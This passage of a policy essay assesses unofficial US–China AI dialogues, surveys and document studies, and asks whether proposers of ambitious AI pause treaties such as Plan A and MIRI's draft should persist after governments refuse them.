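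Participants who learn something useful still have to tell someone in government. According to Founders Pledge, each side usually expects the other to brief its own officials. American briefings can be very informal. One former official said that he and a retired general could talk to their old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". This works as long as those colleagues are still in office. Ruhl also notes that some dialogues seem to lean slightly liberal, so their members may have fewer people to call under a Republican president.

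In an essay for China Focus, a blog at the University of California San Diego, Yaqi Li argues that the researchers in unofficial dialogues and the specialists who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups. Li says foundations concerned with AI safety support the researchers, while the specialists tend to work at think tanks that want to preserve America's technological lead and rely on government contracts or donors close to the defence industry. Li concedes that a few people belong to both groups, and gives no count of who briefs Congress. The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

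Chinese participants are usually closer to their government, so what they learn may reach an official faster. But Li points out that this closeness leaves Western colleagues unsure whether a Chinese co-author is giving their own view or the state's. Guest and colleagues expect the closeness to limit what Chinese participants can say, so the people who know most about Beijing's position may be less free than others to explain it.

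Officials have no duty to reply to what they hear. David Edelman, a former American official, has spent seven years in the Brookings Institution's AI dialogue with Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says governments have "total deniability" and can take up some of the ideas or walk away. That makes it safe to explore ideas in a dialogue, but if a ministry never responds to a proposal, participants can't tell whether it rejected the idea, is still considering it or never read it. Edelman adds that officials don't have much time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies.

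Sometimes a government has no position for proposers to discover. Kimmel thinks both governments are only beginning to develop theirs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither has a system for combining technical testing, national security and diplomacy. An American who asks what China wants may therefore get different answers from different ministries. Chinese experts face a similar problem in Washington, where Semafor found in May 2026 that opinion on AI talks with China was divided, and that the divisions did not neatly follow party lines.

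Kimmel, a former diplomat, suggests that governments ask outside experts for what they need. After the May summit, Washington invited public comments on a new US–China Board of Trade. He wants it to do the same for AI and ask, for example, which safety efforts would suffer if the other government took no part. He also wants officials to follow the unofficial dialogues more closely and explain what they still need to know. Officials probably don't do this regularly, since he saw a need to recommend it.

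### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue Edelman attends is the strongest counterexample to this picture. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began it in October 2019 to discuss AI and national security. According to China Focus, it has held twelve rounds, involving nearly 40 experts, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Its most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026.

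MacCarthy and Schonander say the dialogue helped prepare the 2024 official talks in Geneva. This is plausible, since both covered the same subjects and some participants in the dialogue had contacts in government. But MacCarthy and Schonander have also written for Brookings, and they don't show what would have happened without the dialogue.

Geneva is also an awkward success for the unofficial dialogue to claim. The dialogue may have helped persuade the governments to meet, but Ryan Hass, the former American official who interviewed Edelman for Brookings, calls the talks "shambolic". He says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. Five years of unofficial meetings should have helped participants find out what the other government wanted to discuss. Either they didn't learn this or the officials didn't use it.

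The glossary has had a similarly limited effect. It should prevent some misunderstandings of the kind that slowed the nuclear talks. But Li writes in China Focus that there is no mechanism for passing its definitions to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for the US government. He suggests appointing people to pass such work on to the standards bodies in both countries.

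Officials may have been more receptive to recent work. In 2026, Brookings published a report on the risks of non-state actors using AI, the subject Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chose for the official dialogue that May. The report might have influenced him, but Anthropic's Mythos model had just given officials an obvious reason to worry about the same risks.

Hass says the dialogue's progress has been "jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance. If he is right, a funder who judged it after one bad year might give up too soon. A funder could also read too much into good years, since the nuclear dialogue had some and still didn't lead to regular official talks.

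### The warning of 2020

Unofficial and semi-official dialogues seem to have conveyed one urgent message much better. According to the one former policymaker whom Founders Pledge cites, the Pentagon learned through several of them that the Chinese military feared an American attack in 2020. General Mark Milley reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart, General Li, by phone: "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

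If the account is accurate, the route worked under favourable conditions. Chinese officials wanted the Pentagon to hear them, and their message was short. They could send it through more than one dialogue, so American officials could compare what they heard in each. The reply was a phone call, which required no change in American policy.

A negotiating position on AI inspections is much harder to pass on this way. It would have many conditions, and the government might not have settled it. Beijing would also have a reason to hide what it was willing to concede, since revealing this too early could weaken its bargaining position. The 2020 case is therefore good evidence that unofficial channels can carry a warning when a government wants to send one, but not that people can use them to learn what a government would rather keep private.

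### Kimmel's survey

People can know the same history and still disagree about what official talks might achieve. Shortly before the Washington summit of September 2026, Kimmel published a survey measuring this disagreement between seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. The former officials had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden.

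Both groups rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, given the many ways US–China talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

The former officials put feasibility above 50% only for nuclear risk and for using new AI models to fix open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also saw the topics as more urgent. The governments had already issued a statement on nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles on open-source software might help, but that fixing the software would require close cooperation.

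He also combined the ratings for feasibility and value. Four topics did best:

- the risk that present or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The governments could discuss all four without limiting how powerful a system either country may build. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely soon and recommends starting with a working group that exchanges information.

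The former officials may have been more pessimistic because they knew how easily talks with China collapse. They may also have been generalizing from disputes over climate or trade that are a poor guide to AI. The other group probably knew more about Chinese AI experts, but may have mistaken those experts' enthusiasm for the government's. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

Thirteen people, found through Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, are also too few to represent either profession. Changing one person's rating from 2 to 4 would raise the average by almost 0.3 points among the seven former officials and by a third of a point in the group of six. Respondents who know the same person may also think alike. And their ratings are estimates of what governments would do, not statements from the governments themselves.

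No outcome has yet shown which group was right, because by the end of November the official dialogue had hardly begun to work through such a list. Even later results could mislead, because the topics are likely to fail together. A crisis over Taiwan could stop progress on all twelve, and the pessimists would then seem to have understood AI diplomacy even though the crisis had caused the failures.

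### Looking for agreement in documents

Researchers who can't question officials can read what governments publish. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) did this for the University of Oxford in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, looking for common ground. The same eight people explained their method more fully in a conference paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), so the two publications count as one study.

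In April 2024 the team collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports that companies released with new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they covered. This produced 430 quotations.

The team then judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views. Two authors rated each subject separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team didn't calculate how often the separate ratings matched, so it is hard to tell whether another team would reach the same ones.

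Siddiqui and colleagues found that the published US and Chinese positions overlapped strongly on telling users how AI systems work, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested groups. They rated the overlap as moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and several kinds of testing. Overlap was weak on "input controls", a category that includes the limits on computing power that the most ambitious plans depend on.

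Even where the overlap was moderate, similar terms could hide different aims.

| Subject | American documents | Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical weapons | Ask how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already do | One benchmark groups hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as illegal content |
| Registration | Developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Providers register services that could mobilise the public |
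| Outside auditing | Companies promise independent testing | A company can hire a third party if it can't do the testing itself |

A proposer could truthfully say that both countries had supported registering advanced AI, but the American rule was based on the computing power used to train a model, and the Chinese rule on an algorithm's influence on public opinion. An agreement to "register AI" would postpone the argument over which basis to use.

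Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations to learn what each government told people at home, which was a good way to avoid diplomatic politeness. But a government that wants its own companies to test their models may not want a rival to see the results. If both governments already require the same tests for their own reasons, they may not need an agreement. Similar rules also don't show what either government would give up to get the other to sign.

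The documents are also an imperfect guide to government policy. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American ones, and the study relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI. Siddiqui and colleagues published their Oxford report on 20 January 2025. Trump took office the same day and, according to China Focus, revoked Biden's order within hours.

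The conference paper acknowledges the problem and argues that some American aims survived the change of president. It also warns that areas of common ground aren't necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. Its recommendations are modest. The first is that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors.

The part about non-state actors has held up well, because Bessent later chose that subject for the official dialogue. Reading documents therefore seems a reasonable way to find topics for a meeting. Kimmel's panel also favoured talks about non-state actors, but this isn't independent support, since Kimmel took some of his topics from the Oxford report.

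### Why encourage a plan Beijing would refuse?

Chinese experts sometimes sound more interested in ambitious cooperation than their government turns out to be. The simplest explanation is that the experts are worried about AI. aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at a security conference in Munich in February 2026. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could create nuclear, biological and financial dangers.

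These statements are good evidence of concern, especially because Chinese experts also make them to audiences at home. But someone who fears losing control of AI may still oppose American inspectors. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to report safety incidents to each other and discuss loss of control. She also warns against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. An American who remembered only her calls for reporting and discussion would misjudge what she supports.

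A second motive is to look responsible. Kimmel writes that either government may want to talk but do nothing, for the sake of its image or to add an achievement to a summit document. Because Washington rejects global governance of AI, Beijing can support international oversight at the United Nations without much risk of having to accept it soon. A wish to look responsible fits China's public behaviour, but so does a sincere preference for the UN, where American influence is weaker than in arrangements that Washington designs. The evidence for image as a motive is therefore mostly circumstantial.

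The third motive is gain, either from concessions or from delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) provides direct evidence that China wants concessions. It describes the Chinese delegation in Geneva as foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. A Chinese participant with the same aim might encourage a large AI bargain because it could include chips. He could be serious about negotiating and still have no interest in the training limits that his American counterpart cares about.

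The case that China uses talks to delay is weaker. Kimmel reports that some American hawks argue that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which China prefers in some fields. The nuclear record partly supports them. China refused official talks for years and then, as Santoro writes, turned out to be expanding its arsenal rapidly. But Chinese experts had openly said that China was not ready for arms control, so they were hardly pretending that a deal was close. In AI, delay would help China most if the US held back during the talks. So far the US has not held back, and it tightened its chip rules in the week the presidents met in Shenzhen.

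One participant may have all of these motives, and an outsider can't separate them by listening to a friendly conversation. The rules China imposes at home are a better guide because they burden its own companies. The evidence from those rules on dangerous AI is mixed. Siddiqui and colleagues found that in 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a draft AI safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

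## Is it a mistake to keep proposing what governments refuse?

Proposers who know where both governments stand seldom drop a plan because of it. On 26 September 2026, as Xi flew home from Washington, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he also explained why he would not share American AI research: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Plan A asks Washington to slow down and to share research. Proposers with detailed plans treat such a refusal as a fact about this year's politics rather than a judgement on the plan.

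### "Not yet"

On whether governments would implement their treaty, Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They believe the political will would follow if leaders understood the risks.

Plan A depends on a crisis and a future president. In the story, as Scott Alexander summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments" convince the US government that it is losing control, and a wise president then makes China an offer. The AI Futures Project calls this "plausible enough to aim for". Alexander says the project released the plan in the spirit of the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future.

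According to the blogger Dave Friedman, Plan A's FAQ suggests that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate how much superintelligence matters and will change its position once the stakes are clear. He objects that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. This objection is serious because if every refusal shows only that leaders haven't understood, no refusal can count against the plan.

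Authors also lose little when governments say no, less than a minister who promised a treaty and came home without one. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. They already expect the plan to fail, so one more refusal can't embarrass them. The story also places the decision in 2028 or 2029, so it can't be proved wrong in 2026.

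### How much should five refusals count?

An example with invented numbers shows when "not yet" is a reasonable conclusion. Call a plan achievable if both governments would accept it under conditions that sometimes occur. Suppose an observer starts by giving a plan a 20% chance of being achievable, and governments then refuse it five years in a row. They would always refuse an unachievable plan. If they would also refuse an achievable one in 90% of years, the chance that it is achievable becomes

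0.2 × 0.9⁵ ÷ (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 13%.

If they would refuse an achievable plan in only half of all years, the same five refusals bring the chance below 1%.

| Share of years in which governments would refuse an achievable plan | Chance that it is achievable after 5 refusals | After 15 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 5% |
| 75% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% |

People who agree on the history can still disagree about whether to keep proposing cooperation, because they differ on how often good opportunities arise. Someone who expects them to be rare can sensibly continue after five refusals.

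But waiting for a rare opportunity is risky for anyone with a deadline. If one comes in only 10% of years, the chance of at least one in the next three is about 27%. Multiplying this by the 13% chance that the plan is achievable at all leaves about 3.5%, which is below the range that Plan A gives.

They could reply that opportunities will become more common as AI grows more frightening. If the yearly chance of one rose from 10% to 50%, the result would be about 11%, well within their range. This assumption matters most, and 2026 was an early test of it. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face frightened officials as nothing had in 2024, but the two governments agreed only to modest measures.

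The arithmetic also treats each year as an independent test. Five refusals from one president with one set of advisers are weaker evidence than refusals from five different governments. The reason for a refusal can also matter more than the number of refusals. Alexander expects China to accept an enforced tie because it is behind, but Trump refuses to slow down because the US is ahead. If China caught up, the US might become willing and China unwilling. So the plan needs an American president who is frightened enough to give up a lead.

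### Policy windows

The best defence of persistence comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. He found that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see something as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on solutions, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants one. Elections and the public mood change what politicians can do.

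A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to attach their solution to it. Windows usually close quickly, so officials tend to use an idea that already exists. Kingdon thought advocates had to spend years "softening up" their audience with papers, speeches and hearings. Someone who stopped after five refusals would have no proposal in circulation when the window opened.

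His account supports persistence under some conditions. He found that ideas tend to survive among specialists if they look workable, fit people's values and anticipate objections about cost and politics. But he studied only one country, and an AI treaty needs windows to be open in Washington and Beijing at the same time. If each opened independently in one year out of five, both would be open in one year out of 25. A frightening incident could open both together, but it could also lead the two governments to blame each other.

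American politics shifted in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the September summit's agenda. By November, according to KJZZ, growing technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and midterm voters from both parties had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. Trump explained that super intelligence "may be too super" when he announced his "joint guardrails" with Xi.

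The most ambitious ideas have also reached at least one legislator. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One member of Congress can't open a policy window, but Kingdon would expect such statements before one opens.

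### Nunn–Lugar

Research funded by a private foundation at the end of the Cold War fits Kingdon's account well. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, led by David Hamburg, was funding research on what might happen to them. At Harvard, Ashton Carter and several colleagues wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control of the weapons might be lost and what the US could do to help secure them.

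In August hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow soon afterwards and came home worried about who controlled the weapons. He and Representative Les Aspin first proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union, including humanitarian aid, but withdrew the idea that November because too many colleagues disliked sending money abroad during a recession.

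On 19 November Hamburg, Carter and two other experts met Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter briefed a larger group of senators over breakfast two days later. The Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower programme before the month ended, and Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed the law two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The programme later helped remove the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

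Carter and William Perry, another of the experts at the meeting, told this story in *Preventive Defense* (1999), and participants may overrate their own influence. But the timing supports their account, because the experts gave their briefings in the weeks between Congress rejecting one plan and accepting another.

The case offers less support for a training pause than it first appears. Congress spent some money and gave up no weapons, and Moscow wanted the help. The Harvard group wrote its study in months, but foundations had paid over a longer period for a group of people who knew the subject and could get a meeting with senators. Nunn succeeded only after he changed his proposal to address his colleagues' objections.

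Founders Pledge offers a weaker example of preparation. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. On a 1967 visit to Prague that came about through Pugwash, he heard that Soviet leaders were worried the US might befriend China. Two years later he became national security adviser and could act on what he had heard. Christian Ruhl, who tells the story, doubts that Pugwash was decisive, because any adviser might have seen the same opportunity once Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border.

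### Did officials use outsiders' ideas in 2026?

Bessent chose AI in the hands of non-state actors as the subject of the dialogue agreed in May. Siddiqui and colleagues had already recommended that subject in their Oxford report, so the idea was available when Mythos created the demand, though nobody has shown that Bessent took it from them.

September's incident channel also resembled outside proposals. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Bessent's plan for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents was similar to what Dario Amodei had just asked of the UN Security Council. Sam Altman had asked the council for fast, shared incident reporting. But Bessent seems to have made his offer when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September, three days before the two executives spoke, so their speeches can't have been its source.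 Officials could also have thought of a hotline themselves, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963.

Amodei had asked for small agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing went straight to a two-country alert system and left out verification, which an ambitious agreement would need most.

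November's understanding on military AI extended a statement that officials had negotiated themselves in 2024. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The opportunity for an agreement came before outsiders had finished the work that might have made it precise.

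In 2026, officials chose measures that think tanks had been recommending, or that the officials could easily have thought of themselves. They used nothing found only in MIRI's draft or Plan A. A likely defense of both plans is that they were written for a worse crisis than anything in 2026.

### What persistence costs

Writing an ambitious plan takes time that could go to other work. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year's working time on Plan A. Few people understand both AI chips and arms inspections, and the time they spend on treaty articles leaves them less for tasks such as defining which incidents should be reported through the new channel.

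Officials' patience may be limited too. Kimmel, whose survey found former officials more pessimistic than people in unofficial dialogues, writes that AI safety advocates need to hone their message for policymakers "weathered by years of fractious dialogue". He also expects the choices made for the first official dialogue to have an outsized effect. No one has measured whether ambitious proposals reduce officials' goodwill. Publishing one on a website that officials never open probably does no harm, but an expert who gets half an hour with a negotiator and uses it to propose a global pause may not get another meeting.

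Ambitious proposals can also create suspicion. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see a deal like Plan A as "a covert way to contain its rise". Trump sounded suspicious of restraint too when he said in September, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," though he didn't make clear who "they" were. There is little sign of damage so far, since China agreed to the incident channel two months after Plan A appeared. Beijing can easily dismiss a nonprofit's plan as one group's opinion, but the same plan would look more threatening if the American government adopted parts of it while tightening its chip controls.

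The third problem is practical. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Someone preparing for that meeting could use a one-page definition of a reportable incident, but not a ceiling on training runs that both presidents oppose. The working group Kimmel recommends would start with one or two subjects and could move on to closer cooperation later. Even Chris McGuire, who doubts that the relationship can support much more, thought talks could build some confidence, according to VOA.

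### How the authors reply

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, lists ten common criticisms of the plan, beginning with "America would never do it" and "China would never do it". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply by the plan's writers to one of their critics, accepts part of this, saying that the plan "will obviously never happen exactly as we laid out". It quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and points out that the Normandy landings did not go to plan either.

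This is a good answer to people who complain about details, but a poor one to people who think the governments will refuse altogether. The Allied governments had already decided to invade France when the planners set to work, so planning could make that decision easier to carry out. Plan A, by contrast, "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend", as Kokotajlo told Lawfare.

Their second reply is that critics should compare the plan with real alternatives, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices. Algorism reports this reply, from the plan's postscript, in a friendly essay on the plan's weak points. Alexander likewise wants readers to treat Plan A as a minimum standard, and to ask any politician with another AI policy whether it leads to an outcome as good. The comparison is fair as long as it includes the chance of success. A plan that would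 end well but has a 3% chance of happening may be worth less than a smaller measure that governments would probably accept.

Kokotajlo also uses history to answer the objection that rivals can't work together this closely. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the US and the Soviet Union were basically enemies until the Second World War made them allies, and that their staffs were then constantly in touch even though Moscow was spying on the atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working like that on AI. The example shows that relations can change in months. But Washington wanted the Soviet army to be as strong as possible after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, whereas in an AI pause each government would still want the other to be weak.

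Scher and colleagues argue that waiting makes an agreement harder. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. Their treaty would ban training at 10²⁴ operations and begin monitoring at 10²². At the estimated rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. This is a good reason for haste, but it also limits how long an AI treaty can be shelved. A health reform from 1984 might still have worked in 1994, but the numbers in MIRI's draft of November 2025 will be out of date by about 2030.

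### Telling useful persistence from repetition

Nunn's experience and the 2026 agreements suggest three tests for a plan that governments keep refusing. It should name a first step that someone in office could take now, state what would be grounds for abandoning it, and be revised when officials respond. The table applies these tests to MIRI's draft and Plan A.

| Test | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
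| A first step someone could take now | Yes: confidence-building and transparency measures between countries | Yes, but mostly measures for the US alone |
| Conditions for giving up | Technical ones only | Technical ones only |
| Revision after official responses | None yet, though negotiators could change the thresholds | Kokotajlo has changed the order of steps, for reasons of his own |

Both pass the first test, so they offer more than a distant treaty. The AI Futures Project has an "incremental AI policy wishlist", which according to Rodriguez and Cox includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection and a rule that companies use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. The project also wants to limit how far companies' internal models can get ahead of the ones they release, an idea that one of the plan's critics likes.

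Most of this is for Congress and American agencies, so it gives a diplomat little to discuss with China. The verification equipment would give them more to discuss. Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. American and Chinese engineers could test a few devices together without either government promising to use them. MIRI's opening measures suit diplomats better, but they closely resemble what cautious think tanks already recommend, so a government could adopt them without moving any closer to the treaty.

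Neither plan does well on the second test. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments in AI would make reliable monitoring impossible. Alexander says much the same about a future in which small research computers could train dangerous models. He also admits that if AI brings only "a few cool gee-whiz" inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". These are real conditions, and many proposers offer none, but they concern technology. Neither Alexander nor Scher and colleagues say what a government would have to do, or refuse to do, to convince them that no deal was coming.

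A good condition would specify a kind of crisis in advance. In the earlier example, suppose that governments would accept an achievable plan in half of all serious crises. One refusal during such a crisis would cut the chance that the plan is achievable from 13% to about 7%, the same drop that six or seven refusals in ordinary years would cause. Authors could commit now by writing, for instance, that if an AI system causes mass deaths and the two governments don't test inspection equipment together within a year, they will stop campaigning for a joint pause. Without such a commitment, they can always say after a refusal that the crisis wasn't serious enough.

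On the third test, Kokotajlo deserves some credit for now wanting the US to go first, but his reason is based on technology, not on anything officials said. MIRI's draft came out before the 2026 talks began, so a fairer test will be whether its next version makes use of them. PauseAI has had more time to respond, but in May 2026 its proposal for a global pause was still the version of 9 October 2024, which predates the nuclear statement and Washington's refusals in Paris and at the UN.
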